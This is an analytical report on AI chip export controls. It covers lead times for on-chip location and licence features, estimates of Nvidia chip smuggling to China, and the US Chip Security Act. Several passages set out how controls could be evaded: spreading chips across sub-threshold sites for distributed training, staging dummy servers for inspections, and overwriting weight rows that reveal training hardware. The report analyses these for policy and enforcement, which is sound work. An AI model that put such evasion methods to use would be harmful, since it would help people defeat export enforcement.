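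Before any of this starts, a major design change typically takes two to three years from concept through validation, according to CSIS. If capacity doubles every year, a change decided on in December 2026 would reach 90% of capacity between spring 2032 and spring 2033. Ansari cites a similar estimate for governance features: 18 months to four years of development, then four years until enough chips have them. Four years of doubling would cover 94% of capacity, which agrees well with the first calculation. Both may be optimistic, because FlexHEG's prototypes are already behind schedule.

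The percentages also don't show the full effect of waiting. At 90% coverage, the other 10% is every chip that existed when the feature was introduced. If capacity doubles each year, introducing the feature two years later would leave four times as much computing power permanently without it.

Ansari adds that governments can impose such features only while a few firms in friendly countries make nearly all the advanced chips. In his pessimistic scenario, that leverage erodes by about 2032, and in his optimistic one, by about 2036. The dates are rough, but they leave little time for a project that takes six years or more.

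However, a long lead time can also be a reason never to build the control. Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms make training compute three times as effective each year. If that continued for 5.8 years, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need fewer than 20. A control meant to keep someone from obtaining that model would be obsolete by the time it was ready. A control meant to limit the largest training runs would stay useful longer, since leading developers use efficiency gains to train more capable models.

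### Old chips at many small sites

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has worked out what someone could do with chips that escape the controls. He considers a proposed international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer could avoid this by spreading the chips across many sites, each just below the limit. Each site would train its own copy of a model for a number of steps, then compress its changes and send them over an ordinary broadband connection. The sites would combine the changes and continue training.

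This wastes a lot of computing, and Rahman's simulator estimates how much:

useful compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = useful compute × χ.

η (eta) is below 1 because the copies drift apart between exchanges and compression loses information. The second factor, χ (chi), accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

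In one case, 34 sites, each with 16 Nvidia GH200 chips, together perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in two years. With η at 0.37, this is equivalent to 10^25 operations in a single data centre, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. With χ at 0.625, the model is about as good as one from an efficient training run of 6.4 × 10^24 operations. The 544 chips and their supporting equipment would cost about $31 million.

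In a larger case, the cheapest way to match the training compute of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is to spread 31,250 A100s, an older chip, across 625 sites of 50 each, at a cost of $441 million. The A100 is often the evader's best choice because it is cheap and plentiful and has a lot of memory for its speed.

Rahman says that location checks and expiring licences can't be added to chips that lack certain firmware, so the gap in coverage will last as long as today's chips remain useful. This is right about the A100, which lacks the hardware to sign timed replies, but too pessimistic about Hopper and Blackwell chips, which have it. An evader could also mix old, untracked chips with newer ones in the same training run.

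These results come from a model whose main efficiency factors Rahman fitted to experiments with no more than 16 copies of an AI model. Applying them to 34 copies is a modest extrapolation compared with the large one needed for hundreds of sites. The biggest published run of this kind used about a twentieth of the 10^25 operations in the $31 million case. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and can keep the project secret for up to two years.

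How much the old chips matter depends on the purpose of the control. For making smuggling unprofitable, the newest chips matter most because smugglers can sell them for the highest prices. But anyone enforcing a limit on training also has to worry about old chips, even if only a few hundred remain. Rahman's remedies rely heavily on measures that don't need new chips. One is to register clusters by memory as well as speed, which he estimates would raise the cost of evading the 10^25 limit by about half.

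### What each premise would defer

The premises give different advice about researching, building and switching on a control.

| Premise | Researching | Building | Switching on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardware is insecure | A reason to do more | Defer off-switches meant to stop a determined holder | Defer until outsiders have tested them |
| Cheaper means would do most of the work | A reason to spend less | Defer costly features | Defer until the cheaper means have had a fair trial |
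| The controls do harm | Little reason to defer | Defer anything that can stop a chip | Defer or limit |
| Waiting costs little | True only if somebody finishes the design first | False for new circuits, largely true for software | True once the feature is on enough chips |

Even if all the premises held, they would not justify neglecting research. Ansari takes a similar position. He wants work to start soon but thinks governments should not pass laws that depend on mechanisms still being researched, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. CSIS likewise wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to review feasibility before the government requires any on-chip control.

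### The value of keeping an option open

An option can be worth paying for even if nobody ever uses it, as with a fire escape. A location feature in every chip would let governments demand signed replies in 2032 if smuggling had become much worse by then. Without the feature, they would have to begin a project that would take years.

Building early is worthwhile, in rough terms, if

p × L > C + H,

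where p is the chance that the control turns out to be necessary, L is the loss from not having it in time, C is the cost of building it, and H is the expected harm from having it in the chips meanwhile.

In an invented example, if there is a 10% chance of needing the control and being without it would cost $2 billion, the expected loss from not having it is $200 million. Adding $50 of circuitry to two million chips would cost $100 million, so the feature is worth building if its expected harm is below the remaining $100 million. If the main danger is an attack that does $5 billion of damage, the chance of such an attack has to be below 2%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so the calculation can't settle whether to build the feature, but it does show that people should focus their debate on the chance of an attack.

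Research has a much better ratio of benefit to harm than deployment, because a tested design that hasn't been deployed can't shut down a data centre. If capacity doubles yearly and engineers have already done 2.5 years of design work, the time from a decision to 90% coverage falls from 5.8 years to 3.3. Research can't shorten the remaining 3.3 years, because customers still have to buy the new chips. Saving that time too would require putting the feature into chips before knowing whether it will be necessary.

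The argument from options can also favour waiting. A company can't remove a circuit from a chip it has sold, so building now gives up the option of leaving it out. This loss is small for a feature that only signs messages.

### Dormant features

The loss is large for an off-switch. Suppose Nvidia shipped chips with licence-checking circuits and a setting that let the chips run regardless of the result. Whoever could change that setting could stop the chips from the day they were delivered. If the setting were in firmware, that would be Nvidia, or a government able to give Nvidia orders. The Malaysian company would be relying on a promise not to use this power, which later governments and managers would also have to keep. The promise would give no protection against an attacker who found a way to change the setting.

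Pressure to use a dormant feature could come quickly. The Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them, but Infobae reports that Foster already plans to propose a bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. The proposal may be reasonable, but a foreign buyer would be unwise to assume that a feature will stay off because its first sponsors intended it to.

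Supporters could require the owner's consent for activation, for example by having the owner install an update. This would address most of the concern about coercion, but a smuggler would decline the update. Sharing control among several governments keeps more of the benefit, though Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail. He also doubts that better engineering alone can overcome the sovereignty objection, since many states will not accept chips that a foreign power can disable. The safer course is to build dormant attestation, which can provide evidence but cannot stop a chip, and to limit off-switches to laboratory research.

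### A research programme with a fixed budget

Hardware controls compete with other work for research funding. A programme with $10 million a year might reasonably put most of it into evaluations, which test what a model can do, or into software safeguards, which stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

One argument for deferring hardware controls is that an evaluation finished this year can affect a model released this year, whereas a new circuit would not be in most chips until the 2030s. Another is that custody checks cannot detect hazardous models that approved companies train on lawfully held chips, while evaluations and safeguards address those models.

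The programme also couldn't put a control into chips by itself. CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs $500 million or more, and only the chipmaker can add a feature to it. Nvidia already pays for work on attestation because cloud customers want it, so an extra $1 million might make more difference in a field with no such customers.

The strongest argument against putting hardware last every year is that its delays are harder to make up. A funder who neglects evaluations in 2027 can partly catch up by hiring more evaluators in 2028, but one who postpones chip security can't buy back the chips that customers installed in the meantime. That favours a small, steady budget for the slowest parts of the work over an attempt to build a whole system.

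The programme could spend $1 million of its $10 million on paying independent laboratories to try to extract device keys from H100s and publish what each extraction cost. If extraction cost $200 per chip, governments would know not to rely on signed replies from those chips without frequent inspections. If it cost $20,000, a timing check would already deter many smugglers, and the case for new circuits would be weaker.

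## The evidence that controlled chips are diverted

The value of a location check depends on how many chips smugglers move, and nobody has been able to count them. BIS has little freedom to investigate inside China, and every other source of evidence covers only the smuggling that leaves a trace.

### Two estimates of the total

The most frequently quoted estimate is that 140,000 AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. It is the median of a simulation in a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist, and the range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper also recommends location checks and rewards for informants.

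Most of the simulation concerns small sellers. Smugglers buy chips through shell companies in third countries and pass them to vendors in China. Journalists had found about 70 vendors openly advertising controlled chips, and Grunewald and Fist found a similar number in their own search of Chinese marketplaces. They therefore assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies them. Middling values of 75 vendors and 130 chips a month give 117,000 chips a year, not far from the final median.

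Grunewald and Fist also modelled cloud companies that serve as fronts. In their model, between one and ten such companies each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40–99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that smugglers relied on vendors alone, a 20% chance that they used both vendors and front companies, and a 5% chance that this overall account was wrong.

The result depends mostly on sales per vendor. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 70 vendors would sell 14,000 chips, while at the top of the range they would sell 840,000. Grunewald and Fist had some reason to assume well above the reported average, because journalists had described single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. But the estimate of 140,000 is largely a judgement about how much the unseen vendors sell. Grunewald and Fist also say they probably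 underestimated how hard smuggling is, since they looked for ways it could succeed.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later and larger estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. The median represents about 466,000 actual chips and would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips made up 1–40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

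Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. First, it updated Grunewald and Fist's vendor calculation of sales inside China, so the rough agreement between the two studies is only weak confirmation of either. Second, it estimated how many chips had left the lawful supply chain by adding up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and increased it to allow for undetected smuggling.

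The size of that increase is very uncertain. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling is discovered, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It acknowledges that rates of 10% and 80% would imply very different totals and that the evidence isn't enough to tell which is closer. Two alleged cases, one involving Super Micro servers and the other a cloud company called Megaspeed, also account for 89% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents.

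### The Super Micro-linked servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China without licences. A company in South-east Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, according to The Vanguard's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went on to China, but the only figure they give is at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

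One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. His plea is about the best evidence available that a large smuggling scheme existed, but it does not prove the $2.5 billion figure or the case against the other two. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and had a trial date of 2 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The third man is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme.

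The case also shows how a custody check can fail. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection, and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The Indian Express dates the staging to December 2025, about seven months after the shipments that prosecutors value at $510 million. If the inspector had sent the servers a challenge to sign, the dummies would not have responded. With a register and regular pings, officials could have noticed within weeks that thousands of exported chips had never replied, but the missing replies would not have shown where the chips were.

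A single inspection can also fail when the chips are real. Grunewald and Fist retell a case in which a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house 2,400 H100s and fool any Nvidia staff who came to inspect. The chips left for China weeks later. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a similar account from unnamed sources, in which chips passed inspection abroad before the equipment was dismantled and shipped to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer.

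The dollar totals in such cases often combine completed and attempted smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu, who has pleaded guilty, and his Texas company, Hao Global, bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of Nvidia chips, but prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* adds that his supplier was in North Carolina, so the chips were sold within the United States before he shipped them abroad with false papers. A location check required only for licensed exports would have missed them all.

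### Customs records and tenders

Trade records can reveal shipments that have not come up in court cases. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had acquired at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, for $1.7 million. Uncredentialed companies supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts.

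These amounts total $15.1 million, about 0.6% of the sum in the Super Micro-linked case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. Some smugglers have told journalists that they label servers as tea or toys, and a search for Nvidia product names would miss those shipments. The records are better evidence of routes and buyers than of quantity.

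Tenders are even weaker evidence, because the supplier may never have delivered what the buyer wanted. Tom's Hardware reports that the New York Times reviewed 3,800 Chinese procurement records and found about 500 in which military units sought Nvidia hardware, which is good evidence of military demand.

Comparing two countries' customs figures can reveal possible smuggling without tracing individual shipments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 100,000 chips at the prices in the Super Micro-linked case. It could include undetected smuggling, which court cases leave out. But trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and many servers contain no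 restricted chips. Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling on this scale.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia. Reports about it include several large sums, but none is the value of chips known to have reached China.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors. According to Shilov's summary in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the newspaper alleged that Megaspeed either re-exported the chips to China or made them available to Chinese companies. These are very different claims, because making chips available could simply mean renting them out. Bloomberg later reported that the company had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips.

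Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI values the missing chips at roughly $1.7 billion. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. A register with regular pings would have shown whether the 50,000 chips were replying from permitted countries. If they were, investigators could have concentrated on who was renting them.

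US officials opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department now leads the criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled American goods, and officials will presume that applications should be denied. The listing is based on a risk of diversion, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

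Chinese loan documents provide stronger evidence about where some chips are. Shanghai Shuoyao offered a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan. The filing listed the rack's serial number and its location in a Shanghai data centre. Bloomberg reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer and a matching model (*Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, carried by The Straits Times). Huang founded Megaspeed, and Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site.

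The same report describes an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to another company at the site in May 2025. The customs document called the goods "storage chassis" (the empty frames of storage servers) but gave them the product code for computing servers. Each one cost $264,108, about as much as a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips. A search for chip names would miss a shipment like this.

### Chips visible from the internet

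In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses located in China. It said it found them by reading reports from an Nvidia program that data-centre operators often use to monitor the health of their chips. Outsiders can read these reports without a password if operators leave the program open to the internet. The Vanguard (2026) reports that the B300s were among 4,724 Nvidia chips at addresses in China, including 374 of the Blackwell generation. The Information traced the B300s' addresses to China Telecom, a state-owned company.

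Lava's method identifies individual chips, because each report includes the exact model and a unique identifier. Its evidence on location is weaker. Lava warned that an operator can route traffic through China while the hardware is somewhere else. If the 32 chips were in Johor, their presence on a Chinese network might mean only that a Chinese customer was renting them. Lava also said that the finding did not establish an export violation.

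No one can estimate a total from these figures either, because Lava could detect only the machines of operators who had left the program exposed, and a careful smuggler would not do that.

### A trace of the chip in the finished model

In November 2026 a research group called UnemploymentLabs reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of six Chinese AI models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released the models since April. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, examined the weights. The method can't test a model whose developer keeps its weights private.

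Before training, software uses a starting number, the seed, to fill the model's weights with random-looking values. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce these values, but where each one ends up in the model depends on the chip. The chip divides the work among threads, and the number of threads depends on how many processing units it has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* gives 132 units for Hopper chips, 148 for the B200 and B300, and 152 for the GB200 and GB300, with 2,048 threads per unit.

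In simplified form, each thread fills one position at a time with the next number from its own list of random numbers. An H100 has 132 × 2,048 = 270,336 threads, so its first thread fills position 270,337 with the second number on its list. A B300 has 303,104 threads, so its 270,337th thread fills that position with the first number on its own list. From that position on, the same seed gives the two chips different arrangements.

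Training changes most of these starting values, but some survive, such as those for words and symbols that never appeared in the training data. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip type for one that would reproduce the surviving values, then tested the result on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that a B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. An H100 produced no such matches. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, while the B300 failed.

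The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had announced what hardware they used, and it agreed with the announcement every time. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12%. The exact matches are more convincing, because a search through trillions of combinations will turn up some coincidences but is very unlikely to turn up one that reproduces 445 whole rows.

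AMD's MI300X chip could conceivably leave the same trace if someone configured it to divide its work in the same way. The researchers ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for the other five models. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) notes that no outside group has fully repeated the tests on physical chips. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, but he does not name them.

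Even if the identification is right, it applies only to the chip that created the starting values. A developer could create these values on one machine and train the model on others, though there would usually be little reason to. The researchers estimate that five of the models needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, assuming all the training ran on Blackwells, but The Vanguard (2026) quotes them as saying they are not confident in such figures.

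The trace doesn't show where a chip is, because a B300 has 148 processing units whether it is in Johor or Shanghai. It therefore can't show that anyone broke the export rules, since Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwell chips abroad, as far as Tom's Hardware could tell in mid-November. For older chips, the trace can't always distinguish a lawful purchase from an unlawful one either. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* (2026) notes that the H100, H200 and H800 all leave the same trace, and Nvidia could lawfully sell the H800 to China until October 2023.

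A senior US official told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not explain how the government knew (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Now that UnemploymentLabs has published its method, developers can remove such signs fairly easily by overwriting the unused rows before they release a model.

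### Half of one percent of what?

Nvidia maintains that diversion is insignificant. After Lava's report, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion came to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* (2025).

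The spokesperson didn't say what total the half of one percent referred to. It may be the "tens of millions of GPUs" mentioned in the same statement. If that means 20 million, half of one percent is 100,000 chips. Epoch AI puts the Super Micro-linked case at about 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of the 20 million, so Nvidia's claim could be true of that case. But the 20 million may include gaming chips, and excluding them would raise the percentage.

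Nvidia's figure might instead be a share of sales in dollars. The full $2.5 billion is less than half of one percent of total sales only if those sales exceed $500 billion, while for the $510 million they need only exceed $102 billion. The figure therefore also depends on how much of the alleged diversion Nvidia counts.

Figures from court cases leave out undetected smuggling. If only a quarter of smuggling is detected, the 0.5% found in court cases would imply a true figure of 2%. That is not far from Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity.

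Export controls are meant to limit China's computing capacity, so diversion is better judged as a share of that capacity than as a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales. The share of sales is a reasonable measure for Nvidia's investors, and it does suggest that nearly all of the company's business is lawful. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's capacity but a third of China's. Nvidia's spokesperson also called diversion a "drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has at home, but Epoch AI's figures contradict this. Even the chips in publicly alleged cases would equal about a quarter of the capacity that China has bought legally or made itself.

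### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Some of this evidence may concern rented chips that never moved, which a custody check would not have flagged.

| Evidence | Smuggled or rented? | Could a custody check have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro-linked servers | Smuggled, on the prosecutors' account | Yes, by showing that the chips never replied |
| C4ADS's shipments and the customs gap | Smuggled, if the goods were restricted chips | Yes, if a register listed the chips |
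| Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips | Unknown | Yes, by showing whether they had moved |
| The rack in Shanghai | In China, by an unknown route | Yes, if a register listed it |
| Lava's 32 B300s | Probably in China, but possibly rented | Yes, by testing their location |
| Six models with Blackwell traces | Unknown | Only if the chips were smuggled |
| ByteDance's chips in Malaysia | Rented | No |

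The last row refers to a Wall Street Journal report, cited by Financial Express, on 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for use by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The chips would cost more than $2.5 billion, as much as all the servers in the Super Micro-linked case. The new US rule on remote access is meant for such arrangements.

Nobody knows how much capacity Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives rough bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. If smuggled chips come to 660,000, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, they are 7% to 50% of smuggled and rented capacity combined. These percentages are approximate because the two estimates cover slightly different periods, but they suggest that even a perfect custody check would have missed at least half of the restricted computing power that Chinese companies obtained, unless smuggling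 is well above Epoch AI's median or renting is below the rough lower bound.

A real check would also have missed some of the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 17% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were A100s, which can't sign a reply, and that the chips smuggled in 2025 were split about evenly between Hopper and Blackwell. By its figures, more than 90% of the chips smuggled over the two years had hardware that could sign. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence checks signatures from Blackwell chips but not Hopper chips, so it could have verified only about 30% of the total. Even that would have required someone to register the chips, including those sold inside the United States, before they reached the smuggler.

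## What United States law requires of exported chips

No American statute yet requires proof of an exported AI chip's location. The Chip Security Act would create that requirement, and so impose a custody control on most of the data-centre AI chips that American firms sell abroad. A separate Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers who uses the chips once they are installed.

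### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes several of its main clauses. In June the bill's sponsor, the Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, turned it into an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) kept much of the committee's wording but softened some of the duties. Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that it had changed very little, which leaves open whether it follows the March version or the June one.

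The June version covers AI chips, and computers containing them, that already fall under US export controls and that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. It does not cover gaming cards, ordinary CPUs, or any chip inside the United States, including those that a smuggler buys from an American seller, as Alan Hao Hsu did.

Each covered chip that goes abroad would need a "chip security mechanism", a way to verify reliably whether someone has diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The definition offers four options:

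- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or from another body that Commerce considers reliable;
- ping-based location verification, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

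The Commerce Department chooses among these and may set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could demand pings from the Malaysian company while accepting a signed statement from an American cloud firm in the next building.

The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. If the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips arrive before Commerce's rule takes effect, the Act appears to require no mechanism for them until someone transfers or re-exports them. BIS could still make signed replies a condition of the company's export licence.

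The March text also orders Commerce to require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. They would also have to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable the mechanism or feed it false data. If 200 of the Malaysian chips had not responded for a month, BIS would hear about all 200, even if 180 turned out to be in a storeroom. Under the June amendment, Commerce's rule "may include" this duty, so Commerce could leave it out. That seems a more serious change than any of the delays, because a seller could then lose contact with 500 chips without having to report it under the Act.

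Both versions allow Commerce to keep a register of where each chip is and who uses it, but neither requires it to. The June text also lets Commerce demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, guards or ships the chips. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. It would also help BIS with ordinary enforcement.

Within two years, Commerce would have to study whether to require stronger mechanisms. In the June version, the study would cover ways to prevent tampering, their effect on a chip's performance, and any new vulnerabilities they might introduce. Commerce would also have to estimate what it would cost to defeat each method at scale. Nobody has published such an estimate for Nvidia's device keys. Commerce would repeat the study every year for three more years.

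Finally, the Act says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing here means restricting a chip outside a permitted area). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, describes this as an explicit prohibition, but the clause only means that the Act itself does not order off-switches. Commerce keeps any powers it has under other laws, and a later Congress could order off-switches in a new law. The June version has a similar clause about location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so it points Commerce towards software, audits and company statements.

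### How the deadlines moved

The bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025 would have taken effect sooner. The table uses Rehman's comparison of the two versions, and its last column assumes that the Act becomes law in late December 2026.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date under the March version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
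| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the study | December 2030 |

If AI computing capacity abroad doubles each year, the capacity installed before the first requirement takes effect would be about 41% larger under the one-year deadline than under the 180-day one. A later update could add pings to many of those chips, but BIS would need some other legal basis to require it.

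These are maximum times, as Rehman acknowledges, and Commerce could act sooner. The June version does add steps that Commerce would have to complete first, a report to Congress within 210 days on the mechanisms it plans to use and then proposed regulations within 270 days. The requirement would have to be consistent with that report's recommendations, whereas the March text calls for verification "to the maximum extent practicable".

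### Which events changed the evidence

Shortly before eight lawmakers introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design computer chips, planned to have regulators track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The bill would have required chipmakers to include location technology before export, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A later draft from the House Rules Committee added on-site audits as an option.

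The main industry objection came on 3 March 2026, when the Semiconductor Industry Association's president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). The objection was reasonable for pings, since nobody had shown that a timing system worked across a worldwide fleet whose holders might be trying to fool it. But it doesn't apply to audits, which are neither new nor on the chip, and a company can comply with the March text through audits if Commerce allows it.

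The committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote showed that both parties supported the bill, but not that the checks would work. A week earlier, prosecutors had added to the evidence of diversion by charging a co-founder of Super Micro over the alleged diversion of servers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the bill new urgency. The broker's guilty plea in October strengthened the allegation.

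Evidence on feasibility also accumulated during the year. In September, CSET judged pings the most cost-effective check. Foster then described his technical discussions with Nvidia, in an account that Infobae retells from MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia's representatives had replied, in effect, "yes, of course we can do it", although Nvidia belongs to the association that called the measures potentially infeasible. As a co-sponsor, Foster has an interest in the answer, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop", which fits his account, and Nvidia has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could comply with a mandate it would rather avoid.

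Nvidia's decision on 30 November to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers is better evidence than a private remark, because the company now has to make the software work at customers' sites. None of this shows that pings would remain reliable if a chip's holder had extracted the keys. The association's word "infeasible" now looks wrong, though "untested" is still largely true.

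CAIS Action Fund complains that trade associations want the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, while opposing the deployment that would validate it. That is a fair complaint about demanding worldwide proof, but Commerce could run a smaller test during the year the Act allows. For example, it could ping the 10,000 Malaysian chips for three months, then send inspectors unannounced to check whether the replies match what is in the racks.

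### Which events changed only the politics

In July the chip provisions seemed stalled. The House passed its defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, while the Senate had failed to begin debate on its own. Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House bill had no provisions comparable to the chip restrictions proposed in the Senate. Whether those restrictions survived therefore depended on the negotiators who would merge the two bills.

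Two events in November helped the bills. Democrats won control of Congress, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with the founder of Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (Korea Times, 2026) describes how sponsors from both parties cited the episode when they called for their bills to go into the defence package. Foster said it had won him more support among his colleagues. But the relationship did not reveal where any of Megaspeed's missing chips were, and investigators had been looking into the company since 2024.

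Lawmakers who interviewed Nvidia's Huang and its top lawyer, Tim Teter, behind closed doors in early December said that each had indicated someone else when asked who was in charge of export compliance. Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying that Nvidia "had no real person in charge". Huang said in his prepared Senate testimony that the company had a team for keeping its technology from bad actors. If Meeks is right, governments have less reason to rely on the seller to police its customers. But the evidence is weak because it is the lawmakers' own summary of a private interview.

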